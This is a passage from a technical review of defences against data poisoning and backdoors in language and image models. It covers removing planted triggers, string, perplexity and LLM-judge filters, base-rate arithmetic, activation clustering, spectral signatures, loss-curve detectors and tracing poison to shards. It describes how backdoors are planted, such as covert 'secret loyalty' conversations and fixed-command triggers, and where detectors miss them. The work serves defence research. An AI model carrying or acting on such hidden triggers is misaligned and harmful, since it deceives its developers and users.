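A developer who knows the trigger can remove a backdoor with little training by showing the model the trigger followed by ordinary text. Bouger and colleagues did this in 20 updates of 1,024 examples, with the trigger in 1% of them, so about 200 examples containing the trigger were enough. But a developer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger. Bouger and colleagues also found that removing one backdoor can suppress others, so developers could plant harmless backdoors of their own and then remove them, in the hope that an attacker's backdoor disappears too. The researchers compare this to vaccination.

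To find out when this works, they measured how strongly each attention head and feed-forward block changed its response to a trigger during removal. This gives a profile of changes d for each removal. For a hidden backdoor b and a different backdoor b′ that the developer removes, they add up the differences between the two profiles over all components:

distance(b′, b) = Σ | d(removing b′) − d(removing b) |

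Both profiles come from text containing b's trigger. When the distance was small, removing b′ usually suppressed b as well. The rank correlation (1 means identical order) between the distance and the remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95 for four Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for two Gaperon models. Attack success tended to stay high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The distance helps explain why removing b′ can suppress b, but a developer can't use it to check whether b has been suppressed, because computing it requires b's hidden trigger.

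The method also works on backdoors planted during pretraining. In Gaperon, whose developers had planted the French and German triggers at that stage, removing either one removed the other. The effect became stronger with a higher learning rate and with more triggered examples in the removal data.

But all eight of their main triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that kind. The researchers tested one trigger of a different form, a row of owl emojis that made the model write positively. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, although removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They point out that removing one of these two backdoors was never likely to remove the other, so the test is weak evidence. An everyday file path would be a harder case than either of these triggers.

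The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds, which is also worrying because the attack of Hu and colleagues likewise produces a fixed string of text. The smaller Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 60.3 to 54.0 while the extra backdoors were being planted, and removal then changed it by at most 0.3 points. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to the additional training on web text, not to the backdoors, but anyone who used this defense on a finished model would still have to accept the lower score.

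Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, use a similar idea without planting any triggers. They first train the suspect model on an extra set of harmless data, in this case science questions, and then make it unlearn that data. Throughout, they also train it on general-knowledge questions so that it keeps its normal abilities. For the unlearning, they take the model's internal representation h of the extra data and push it toward the opposite direction of where it started:

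loss = 1 − cos(h, −h_start)

This loss starts at 2, when h still points in its original direction, and reaches 0 when h points the opposite way. In three models, the method cut attack success from 93–99% to below 1%, while seven competing defenses left it at 13–60%. Accuracy on clean questions stayed within two percentage points of the original. Perplexity on simple stories rose slightly, for example from 5.73 to 6.39 in Mistral. A second version with a cruder form of unlearning did more damage, raising Mistral's perplexity to 10.52.

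These are the best removal figures in any of this work, but they come from an easier setting. Rachapudi and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues found that plain clean data could bring attack success close to zero for backdoors planted that way. Rachapudi and colleagues don't report a control run that trains only on the general-knowledge questions, so we can't tell how much the unlearning contributes. Bouger and colleagues did run such a control, and clean text alone left their backdoors intact.

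The method begins by testing whether the model has a backdoor. Rachapudi and colleagues start to train both the suspect model and a clean one on a new artificial backdoor, and they flag the suspect if its initial loss is lower by more than a set margin. They reason that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. In their experiment, the gap in loss was about the same whether the model already had one backdoor or nine. They tested this on only one model, which had 1 billion parameters, and gave no false positive rate.

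This test needs a clean model for comparison, and someone who downloads a suspect model may not have one. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer may not have one either, because every later version of the model comes from the same poisoned training run. The removal step doesn't need a clean model, so a developer could apply it as a precaution. However, Rachapudi and colleagues haven't tested it on a backdoor planted during pretraining.

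## Searching the data itself for poisoned documents

Removing a backdoor after training is unreliable, so it would be better to find the poisoned documents beforehand. Several methods need only the text, so both dataset curators and model developers can use them. They include searches for known or oddly repeated strings, filters that flag improbable text, and language models that read and rate each example. Each can find some kinds of poison, but poisoned documents are so rare in a web-scale corpus that even an accurate detector flags mostly clean ones.

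### Known strings and unusual repetition

A string search takes a list of suspicious phrases, web addresses or commands and returns every document that contains an exact match for any of them. It is fast, but someone has to know what to put on the list.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for pages produced by tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. Some of these tools trap crawlers in a maze of generated pages, and one serves them text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers knew which addresses to search for because Reddit users had disclosed where copies were running. Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents from three addresses, and one page had also reached FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. This material was not designed around a trigger, but a developer could search for documents from a known source of backdoor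 poison in the same way.

Usually only the attacker knows the trigger, so a developer has to look for strings that recur in a suspicious pattern. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early method called BKI, which finds salient words that occur frequently in the training data and removes every example that contains one. *WeDef* (2022) describes BFClass, which uses a language model to pick out possible trigger words, then narrows them down by how closely each is associated with a particular label. A meaningless word that appears in 100 movie reviews, all labeled "positive", is probably a trigger. A developer can't complete BFClass before training, because its last step compares a trained model's predictions with and without each suspicious word.

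Pretraining text has no labels, but a developer could compare a string with the text that follows it. One simple score is the lift:

lift(s, B) = P(B | s) / P(B)

Here s is a string and B is a feature of the following text, such as a switch to German. If German follows 0.1% of English passages but follows s in all 250 documents that contain it, the lift is 1,000. Many harmless strings score just as high. The same legal text almost always follows a copyright notice, and a heading in a language textbook may always come before German. A developer also has to choose which features to check without knowing the target behaviour. In addition, a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains billions of candidate strings.

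Searches for repeated strings work best when every poisoned document contains the same string. Ordinary deduplication can miss such documents because it looks for documents that are similar as a whole. For example, the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues had little in common except the trigger. String searches cannot detect a trigger that consists of a writing style or a topic, because it has no fixed string to count.

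Hu and colleagues argue that filters based on known signatures or anomalies have little to detect in their everyday file paths. This is convincing for the trigger, since the paths vary and look normal. However, the poisoned documents, about 500,000 in the main runs, also repeated one fixed command. A search for commands that suddenly appear in many unrelated documents might well have found them, though 250 poisoned documents would be harder to find this way.

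### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter uses a language model trained on other data to measure each document's perplexity, which is how hard the text is for that model to predict. The developer flags every document above a chosen threshold, without needing a list of strings to search for. This should work when the poison reads like gibberish or contains a string that clearly doesn't belong.

A perplexity filter, which removes text that a language model predicts poorly, would probably catch the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, because they contain hundreds of random tokens in a row. Their figure of 250 documents is therefore the number that has to reach the model, and a developer using such a filter might have removed many of them first. The web also contains plenty of harmless text with high perplexity, such as tables, part numbers and badly extracted pages, which the filter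 could remove too.

A short trigger in otherwise normal prose is harder to spot because perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens. Suppose ordinary tokens have a loss of 3 and a trigger has five tokens with a loss of 12 each. Adding the trigger to a sentence of 20 tokens raises the average loss from 3 to 4.8, and the perplexity from 20 to about 120. In a document of 1,000 tokens, the same trigger raises the perplexity only from 20 to 21.

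ONION avoids this problem by scoring each word separately. Qi and colleagues compute the perplexity p₀ of a sentence with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They then delete one word at a time and compute the perplexity again. The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where pᵢ is the perplexity of the sentence without that word. If a sentence has a perplexity of 300 and deleting one odd word lowers it to 80, that word scores 220. Deleting an ordinary word might lower it to 290, for a score of 10. Words above a threshold are outliers, and ONION deletes them. The researchers set the threshold as low as they could without hurting a classifier's accuracy on normal sentences.

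ONION is designed to clean inputs before a possibly backdoored classifier reads them, but its developers point out that it can also clean training examples. In one test on movie reviews, it found 76% of the inserted trigger words, and 56% of the words it removed from triggered reviews were triggers. It also removed an average of 0.63 words from each normal review. Most of the words it removed by mistake were rare, and the classifiers' accuracy on clean inputs fell by only about one percentage point on average.

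Qi and colleagues tested ONION on nine combinations of dataset and classifier. It lowered attack success by an average of 49 percentage points when the triggers were rare words and 78 points when they were words of medium frequency. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, the average was only 38 points, presumably because deleting one word from an otherwise fluent sentence doesn't make the text much easier to predict.

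ONION does even worse when no single word is out of place. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested it on a news-classification task against a backdoor triggered by an emotional writing style. After ONION had cleaned the inputs, the backdoor still worked at least 98% of the time. Another attack, CBA, succeeded between 26% and 50% of the time after cleaning, depending on the model.

Ranking training examples by perplexity can also leave a person with many examples to read. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) used GPT-2 to rank a dataset of movie reviews this way. A person who started with the least predictable reviews would have had to read about 20,000 of them to find 80% of the poisoned ones. ONION's word-by-word scoring might be more precise, but it requires 1,001 perplexity calculations for a 1,000-word document, which would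 take a great deal of computation for a whole corpus.

Poisoned text can be more predictable than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports lower median perplexity for poisoned inputs than for clean ones in all three tasks tested. With a false positive rate of at most 5%, a filter for high perplexity caught 2.8% of the poison in questions modelled on MMLU and none of the poison with a meaning-based trigger. Flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught more. A filter for unusually low perplexity might have worked better, but a developer can't know in advance whether poisoned text will have high or low perplexity.

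### Language models as judges

Filters that score a text's form will miss fluent text that is false or harmful. Zhang and colleagues examined code from the service that deliberately serves errors and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples. A public filtering pipeline still passed 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of genuine code.

A language model that reads the content could in principle do better. The developer prompts the model to rate a training example, and it returns a score and usually a short explanation. Because the rating is based on meaning, the model can flag harmful content, such as an assistant encouraging violence, whether the trigger is a rare string, a style or a topic.

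Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a language model as a judge of fine-tuning data. The poisoned conversations showed an assistant encouraging extremist users to take harmful action on behalf of a certain politician. The researchers mixed these with real chatbot conversations from the WildChat dataset, making the poisoned share 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. The judge's instructions didn't mention the politician or the trigger.

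They report precision among the conversations with the highest rating, but not recall. A rough estimate of recall is possible by dividing the number of poisoned conversations found by the number that a random sample of 100 would contain on average:

| Poison fraction | Rated 5 out of 5 | Poisoned | Clean | Precision | Expected poison in the sample | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
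| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 | 71% | 12.5 | 40% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 6.25 | 48% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 3.1 | 32% |

Precision fell by more than half, mainly because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. The judge flagged two clean conversations in every sample, a false positive rate of about 2%, so the drop isn't evidence that the judge got worse. The counts are also so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 92% for the 71% precision, and from about 6% to 79% for the 33%.

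Lamerton and Roger argue that finding even one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. This is reasonable for poison as blatant as theirs, but a sample of 100 is far too small when poison is rarer. Souly and colleagues could plant a backdoor with 90 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 100,000. A random sample of 100 of that set would contain no poison 91% of the time. If a judge flags 40% of the poisoned examples it reads, a developer would have to run it on about 8,300 examples to have a 95% chance of flagging a poisoned one. At a false positive rate of 2%, it would also flag about 170 clean examples, which someone would have to read.

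The test was also fairly easy, because anyone who read the poisoned conversations would have found them alarming. A judge may give a low score to poison that looks harmless, such as technical documentation that presents the attacker's command as a routine step. Lamerton and Roger warn that some attackers could produce training data that passes this kind of monitoring.

Judges also take much more computing power than string searches. Processing a token with a language model takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it, so a judge as large as the model being trained would add about a third to the run's computation if it processed the whole corpus. A much smaller judge would be practical to run but might interpret the text less accurately.

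### Why most flags are wrong

Precision fell in Lamerton and Roger's experiment because clean examples increasingly outnumbered poisoned ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. Let π be the poisoned share of the documents, r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate. Then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens, which is about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. Suppose 250 of them are poisoned, and a filter has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag

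0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned documents

0.001 × 260,000,000 ≈ 260,000 clean documents

Only about one in a thousand flagged documents would actually be poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one clean document in a million.

Real detectors often have much higher false positive rates. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests filters on 19 poisoned datasets of multimodal data, such as images with text. Its own method found an average of 98.4% of the poison and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean examples. VDC, the competing filter with the highest recall, found 46.9% and wrongly flagged 23.0%. If these filters and the judge from the previous experiment performed equally well on the web corpus, they would give the following results:

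| Filter | Poisoned documents found | Poisoned documents left | Clean documents flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical filter | 248 | 2 | 260,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| *TraceGuard* | 246 | 4 | 14 million | 1 in 57,000 |
| VDC | 117 | 133 | 60 million | 1 in 510,000 |
| Judge with 40% recall and 2% false positives | 100 | 150 | 5.2 million | 1 in 52,000 |

The table only illustrates the arithmetic, because nobody measured these rates on web text.

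Using two detectors in a row can increase the share of flagged documents that are poisoned. If the judge read only the documents flagged by the hypothetical filter, and the two made independent mistakes, the judge would flag about 99 poisoned documents and 5,200 clean ones. About one in 50 would then be poisoned, so a person who read a few hundred would very likely find several. The two detectors together miss more poisoned documents than either does alone, but finding one can be enough, because a string search will then find any others that contain the same trigger or command.

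### When discarding everything is cheap

A developer who only wants a clean corpus can discard everything the hypothetical filter flags without checking which flags are correct. This would remove 0.1% of the text and leave two or three poisoned documents. Dolma 3's ordinary quality filters already remove far more text than that. Even losing 5.4% might be acceptable for a developer with more web text than the training run needs.

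The flags create much more work if people have to check them. At one minute per document, checking 260,000 documents would take one person more than 4,300 hours, or over two years of full-time work. Someone would have to do this before accusing a supplier, for example, because a flag that is wrong 999 times out of 1,000 is no evidence against the supplier.

False positives may also be concentrated in certain kinds of text. ONION mostly made mistakes on rare words, so a perplexity filter might remove a lot of specialist writing, dialect or text in small languages. If all 260,000 false positives came from a language with a million documents in the corpus, the model would lose about a quarter of its training text in that language, which an average over the whole corpus would not show.

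Fine-tuning data is harder to replace, because people often write it for a particular purpose and there is much less of it. *GradSentry* compares several filters for such data and reports that one, CUBE, found most of the poison but apparently also flagged many clean examples. Models trained on the remaining data were less accurate. Forethought lists as an open research question whether developers can cheaply filter out a wide range of poison without making models less capable or raising more false alarms.

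### How much recall is enough

Some poisoned documents will get past any realistic filter, so the number left matters more than the percentage removed. If an attacker plants n documents and the filter has recall r, n(1 − r) of them remain. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. To leave fewer than 100, a filter needs

r > 1 − 100/n

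| Poisoned documents planted | Recall needed to leave fewer than 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | more than 60% |
| 500 | more than 80% |
| 1,000 | more than 90% |
| 10,000 | more than 99% |
| 500,000 | more than 99.98% |

The figure of 100 comes from one simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters and isn't a general safety limit. In fine-tuning, as few as 20 poisoned examples could plant a different backdoor. When Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents for their agent backdoor, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the finished model. Developers don't know which kind of backdoor an attacker is trying to plant, so they have no safe number to aim for.

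Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall, partly because a small amount of poison can be enough. The table supports this for large attacks such as their main runs, which used about 500,000 poisoned documents. If an attacker plants only 250, a filter that misses a third of them could still stop the gibberish backdoor.

Even an imperfect filter makes an attack harder. If it removes 99% of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the final corpus has to get 25,000 past all the other stages. At the odds Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, this means commenting on about 19 million web pages instead of 190,000. This assumes that the attacker can't find out which documents the filter will miss. Forethought worries that an attacker could keep revising poisoned documents until they pass a company's filter, and suggests that companies restrict who knows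 how their filters work.

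## Using the training run to expose poisoned examples

A poisoned example can pass a filter and still change a model trained on it. In several methods, the developer looks for signs of that change instead of judging the text or image itself. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, records how it processes each example, removes the examples that stand out, and trains a new model on the rest. Unlike tracing a bad output back to its source, this doesn't require anyone to have seen the backdoor triggered.

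The backdoored network in *BadNets* classifies stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs. It relies on the sticker to do this, rather than on the number and shape it uses to recognize real speed-limit signs. Its internal activity should therefore differ between the two kinds of sign, even if the trigger is too faint for a person to notice.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this idea into an algorithm. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who attacked face recognition.) It has six steps:

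1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations, the outputs of its neurons, in the last hidden layer before the answer.
3. Separate the activations by class.
4. Compress them to ten numbers per example with independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique.
5. Split each class into two groups with k-means, which assigns every example to the nearer of two centers and moves the centers until they settle.
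6. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The sixth step is necessary because k-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide whether a class was poisoned. The simplest is to compare the sizes of the two groups, since clean classes split fairly evenly (70 to 30 at worst), while a poisoned class split into a large clean group and a small poisoned one. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. It was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually at least 0.15 for poisoned ones, but two poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10.

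The most reliable way to tell whether a suspect group was poisoned was to train another network without it and have that network classify the group. The score is the number of examples that got their original label divided by the number that got the most common other label. A score below 1 indicates that the group is poisoned. The poisoned groups scored 0.13 or less and the clean ones 3.5 or more, so any threshold between those values would have separated them. The drawback is that the method requires another training run.

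With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering the network's activations put 99.97% of images in the right group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also separated all the poisoned examples from the clean ones in road signs and movie reviews. It still worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one varied class. But poison made up at least 10% of the target class in these tests, and the researchers couldn't get a backdoor to work on road signs with 10% or less.

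### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the same kind of internal data but replaced the clustering with a score for each example. Let R(x) be the network's representation of example x, a list of numbers taken from one of its later layers. The developer sets an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples and then, for each class:

1. Computes the average representation R̄ and subtracts it from every R(x), which centers the data on zero.
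2. Finds the top singular vector v, the direction along which the centered representations vary most.
3. Scores each example by its squared projection on that direction:

τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

4. Removes the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the upper bound.

The developer then trains a new network on the remaining examples. The method works if the poisoned examples are far enough from the clean ones to determine the direction v.

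Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabeled images with a small mark to a class of 5,000. In nine of the 16 main runs, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, too few to keep the backdoor working. After retraining, the attack succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never trained on poisoned images. The method also found every poisoned image in a "pets" class that combined cats and dogs, where the clean images were more varied.

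It also removes many clean images. With an upper bound of 250, the developer discards 375 images from each class, or 3,750 over ten classes. At most 250 of those are poisoned, so precision is below 7%. Losing 7% of the clean images did little harm here, since accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92% and 93%.

### Why a small share of poison disappears

These were good results for 2018, but they depend on how much of a class is poisoned. Imagine a line that runs from the center of the clean examples, at 0, to the center of the poisoned ones, at distance d. If a share e of the examples is poisoned, the overall average lies at ed. The clean center is then ed away from the average and the poisoned center (1 − e)d away. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the two shares gives the variance that the poison adds along the line:

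(1 − e)(ed)² + e((1 − e)d)² = e(1 − e)d²

The same term appears in the proof by Tran and colleagues. They also show that the method is certain to separate the two groups if d² is at least 6/e, with d measured in standard deviations of the clean data. This condition is sufficient, and they did not try to find the smallest possible constant, so the method can work at shorter distances.

| Poisoned share | Added variance at d = 4 | Distance that guarantees separation |
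|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.44 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 11 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 77 |
| 250 documents in 260 million | 0.000015 | 2,500 |

Suppose the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. With 5% poison, the variance along the line is 1.76, so the line is easy to find. With 0.1% poison, it is only 1.016, and any harmless direction with slightly more variance will hide it. Chance alone can produce such a direction, since in a sample of 5,000 examples with 64 features each, the largest variance would typically be about 1.24 even if every true variance were 1.

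A developer who knew the right direction could still use it to find the poisoned examples. At d = 4, the squared scores of poisoned examples would average about 17, compared with about 1 for clean ones, however rare the poison was. But with so little poison, the top singular vector points in a different direction.

Activation clustering has the same weakness. K-means searches for the split with the most variance between the two centers. Splitting off the poison again gives e(1 − e)d², while cutting a bell-shaped cloud of clean examples through the middle gives about 0.64. At 0.1% poison, the second value is much larger, so k-means would cut the clean data in half instead of isolating the poison.

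This matters because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the corpus, while the variance added by a fixed number of them is inversely proportional to the corpus's size. In a corpus of 260 million documents, a harmless topic that makes up 1% of the documents and lies equally far from the rest would add about 10,000 times as much variance as the 250 poisoned documents.

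Class labels partly solve this problem for image classifiers, because the poisoned examples' share of a single class is the one that matters. In the face-recognition attack, that share was about 1%.

A subtle trigger can also make d smaller. The 2021 survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports poor separation between poisoned and clean representations when the trigger is a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

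### How the loss changes during training

Defenders can also record the loss on each example after every epoch, which is one full pass through the training data. The curve shows how quickly the model learned that example and how stable its prediction was afterwards. Anti-backdoor learning flags examples whose loss falls unusually early, on the assumption that a backdoor is easier to learn than anything else in the data.

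That assumption often fails. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), Gao, Peng and colleagues found lower losses for images with an ordinary patch trigger but higher losses for Narcissus, the correct-label attack mentioned earlier. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues found that losses for Narcissus were higher during the first ten epochs and lower after that. The two teams used different networks and training settings, which probably also affect how losses change during training. A rule that flags only low losses, or only high ones, will miss some attacks.

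Gao and colleagues designed their method, Telltale, for companies that buy data from many contributors and have no examples they know to be clean. It looks for unusual curves of any shape:

1. Train normally until the loss on separate validation data levels off, continue for a fixed number of epochs, and keep only the losses from this last period. In one CIFAR-10 run, these were epochs 93 to 120.
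2. Compress each curve with an autoencoder, a network that learns to squeeze a sequence into a few numbers and rebuild it.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the result as a mixture of slow and fast fluctuations.
4. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense regions and doesn't need to know how many there are.

Telltale uses DBSCAN, set to treat a region as dense if it has at least four points within a radius of 5. It has no cut-off based on an expected amount of poison. Ideally, clean data forms a single group and poisoned examples fall outside it. The paper's "detection accuracy" is what this report calls recall.

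| Data | Poisoning rate | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch trigger | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger that works on one class only | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), trigger that works on one class only | 1% | 98.65% | 0.75% |
| Spoken digits | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Movie reviews | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
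| Short questions | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| CIFAR-10, no poison | 0% | – | 1.24% |

These results are strong, but slightly weaker than those stated in the paper's opening summary, which gives a recall of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% in all evaluations. Recall was lower than that on the spoken digits, and the false positive rate was higher on both ImageNet and the clean dataset.

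The Narcissus result is the most relevant to rare poison, because only 25 of 50,000 images were poisoned. Telltale found 24 of them, but at a false positive rate of 0.61% it would also have flagged about 305 clean images, for a precision of about 7%. On the dataset without poison, the false positive rate of 1.24% amounts to 620 images, more than the total flagged in the poisoned dataset. A company therefore couldn't tell from the number of flags whether anyone had attacked it. Someone would have to inspect the flagged images, and checking for wrong labels wouldn't reveal the poisoned ones, because Narcissus images are correctly labeled.

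Some of the mistakes do less damage than you would expect from the error rates. Telltale missed 67 images poisoned with a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, but 40 of them didn't lead the backdoored network to choose the attacker's class anyway. The network misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale wrongly flagged.

Each step seems to improve detection. When Gao and colleagues used the whole loss curve instead of only its last part, recall for Narcissus fell to 84% and the false positive rate rose to 4.34%. Leaving out the Fourier transform in a test with an ordinary backdoor raised the false positive rate to 40%. If the radius was still 5 in that test, it may have been wrong for untransformed data, so the 40% figure may exaggerate the transform's benefit.

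They also tried an attack that makes poisoned and clean examples look alike in the network's internal representation. According to their paper, the attack had already evaded activation clustering and spectral signatures. Telltale found 95.33% of the poisoned examples, with a false positive rate of 1.97%. But the attack wasn't designed to disguise loss curves, so this result is weak evidence of how Telltale would perform against an attacker who knows the defender is using it.

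### Several backdoors at once

Most tests of detectors plant one backdoor at a time, but several attackers could poison the same public dataset without knowing about one another. Alex and colleagues tested this case by planting five to seven backdoors in each image dataset. The networks learned nearly all of them, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

The methods from 2018 did badly. The table gives the average attack success on CIFAR-10 after each defense removed suspicious images and the network was retrained.

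| Defense | One backdoor at a time | Seven backdoors together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Activation clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% |
| Spectral signatures, removing 15% of the data | 21.7% | 46.4% |

Activation clustering assumes that each class contains at most two groups, which fails when two attacks target the same class. Its poor result against single backdoors is more surprising. Most of the wrong-label attacks poisoned 1% of the dataset, or about 9% of the target class, close to the 10% at which the method had worked almost perfectly in the original digit experiment. One possible reason is that Alex and colleagues judged the groups by silhouette score, which Chen and colleagues had found less reliable than retraining without the suspect group. The final figures may therefore understate how well the clustering itself worked.

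Alex and colleagues propose a defense called BaDLoss, which compares loss curves with those of 250 images known to be clean. The developer trains a network for 30% of the usual number of epochs and records the loss on every image after each one, ignoring epochs in which the average loss suddenly spikes. For an image with loss curve s, BaDLoss finds the 50 most similar clean curves g and adds up the logarithms of the distances:

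score(s) = Σ ln(‖s − g‖ + ε)

The tiny constant ε only prevents an error when a distance is zero. The developer removes the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

| Dataset | Average attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1% → 8.0% | 91.8% → 88.4% |
| German road signs | 89.2% → 10.3% | 97.1% → 94.8% |
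| Imagenette, ten classes of larger photographs | 72.8% → 19.2% | 90.9% → 85.6% |
| ImageNet | 88.6% → 15.6% | 58.0% → 54.5% |

The paper gives a second figure for CIFAR-10 with the same settings, 11.35% instead of 7.98%, but the difference doesn't change the overall conclusion. The averages hide some failures. One backdoor, a faint pattern of stripes on correctly labeled images, still worked 46% of the time on ImageNet and 53% on Imagenette, where it worked 57% of the time without any defense.

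The 40% threshold is so high that most of the images BaDLoss discards are clean. About 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so even if BaDLoss removed all of them, at least 16,000 of the 20,000 images it discarded were clean, a false positive rate of at least 35%. On ImageNet, with 0.28% poison, fewer than one in a hundred discarded images can have been poisoned. When Alex and colleagues discarded only 20% of CIFAR-10, average attack success was still 60%, so many poisoned images must have looked less unusual than thousands of clean ones.

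BaDLoss also discarded clean images unevenly, removing 25.5% of those in the most common classes of German road signs but 52.5% in the rarest. A network sees fewer examples of a rare sign, which probably makes its loss on them less steady. BaDLoss is therefore better suited to cleaning a dataset when the developer can spare some clean images than to identifying poison or accusing a supplier.

### From labeled images to running text

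All of these methods rely on conditions that are normal for image classifiers but not for language models. Activation clustering and spectral signatures need class labels, and loss curves need a model trained on the same examples many times. Gao and colleagues' text experiments met both conditions, using small networks that sorted movie reviews into positive and negative or questions into six types, trained for 50 and 100 epochs. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, but its procedure still goes through the training set label by label. Alex and colleagues explicitly exclude language models from their study.

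In pretraining, a developer could use groups of similar documents in place of labels. For 250 poisoned documents to make up 5% of a group, the group could have only 5,000 documents, so a corpus of 260 million documents would be divided into 52,000 groups. If spectral signatures removed 375 documents from each group, the developer would discard almost 20 million. The method would also work only if all the poisoned documents were in the same group, but grouping by topic would scatter documents that share only a trigger.

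Language models carry an internal signal of a trigger. Antoun and colleagues found features that show this in the Gaperon models, but they needed prompts containing a known trigger to find them. A developer searching a corpus for poisoned examples doesn't know the trigger.

Loss curves don't need labels, but a language model is usually trained on most pretraining documents only once, which gives a single loss per document. A developer could save copies of the model during training and run the whole corpus through each one afterwards. Each copy would take a third of the training run's computation, so 15 copies (the number of epochs BaDLoss recorded on ImageNet) would take five times as much as the run itself. Checking a random 1% of the corpus would take only 5% of the run's computation, but that sample would contain only two or three of the 250 poisoned documents. As with perplexity filters,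 the loss would also have to be recorded for short passages instead of whole documents.

Fine-tuning is closer to the conditions in which these methods have worked. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained on each fine-tuning example five times. But five losses per example make a much shorter curve than the ones Telltale used, and in a large fine-tuning set, too, a tiny share of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

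Using a small model to search pretraining data would reduce the computation needed. Souly and colleagues' smallest model learned the gibberish backdoor as readily as their largest, and training it on the larger model's whole corpus would take about 5% of the computation used to train the larger model. Computing losses with 15 saved copies of the small model would bring the total to a little under 30% of the large run. But a small model may not learn the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger rarely worked in their smallest model, so poisoned documents might leave little trace in a small model and still plant a working backdoor in a large one.

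## Finding which shard or document the poison came from

A developer who learns that a model has a backdoor will want to trace it to its source so they can remove the poisoned data and perhaps stop using whoever supplied it. This is much easier if the poisoned documents are all in one shard than if they are spread across many.

Take the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in all, with which Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor. Suppose the developer splits a corpus of 260 billion tokens into 10,000 shards of 26 million tokens each. If all 250 documents are in one shard, they make up

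420,000 / 26,000,000 ≈ 1.6%

of its text. If each document lands in a random shard instead, the expected number of poisoned shards is

10,000 × (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁵⁰) ≈ 247

and nearly all of these contain a single poisoned document. The table assumes that an average document has 1,000 tokens, so that a shard holds about 26,000 documents.

| | All in one shard | Scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
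| Poisoned shards | 1 | about 247 |
| Poisoned share of the text in such a shard | 1.6% | 0.0065% |
| Chance that 300 random documents from such a shard include poison | 94% | 1% |
| Share of the corpus lost by discarding every poisoned shard | 0.01% | 2.5% |

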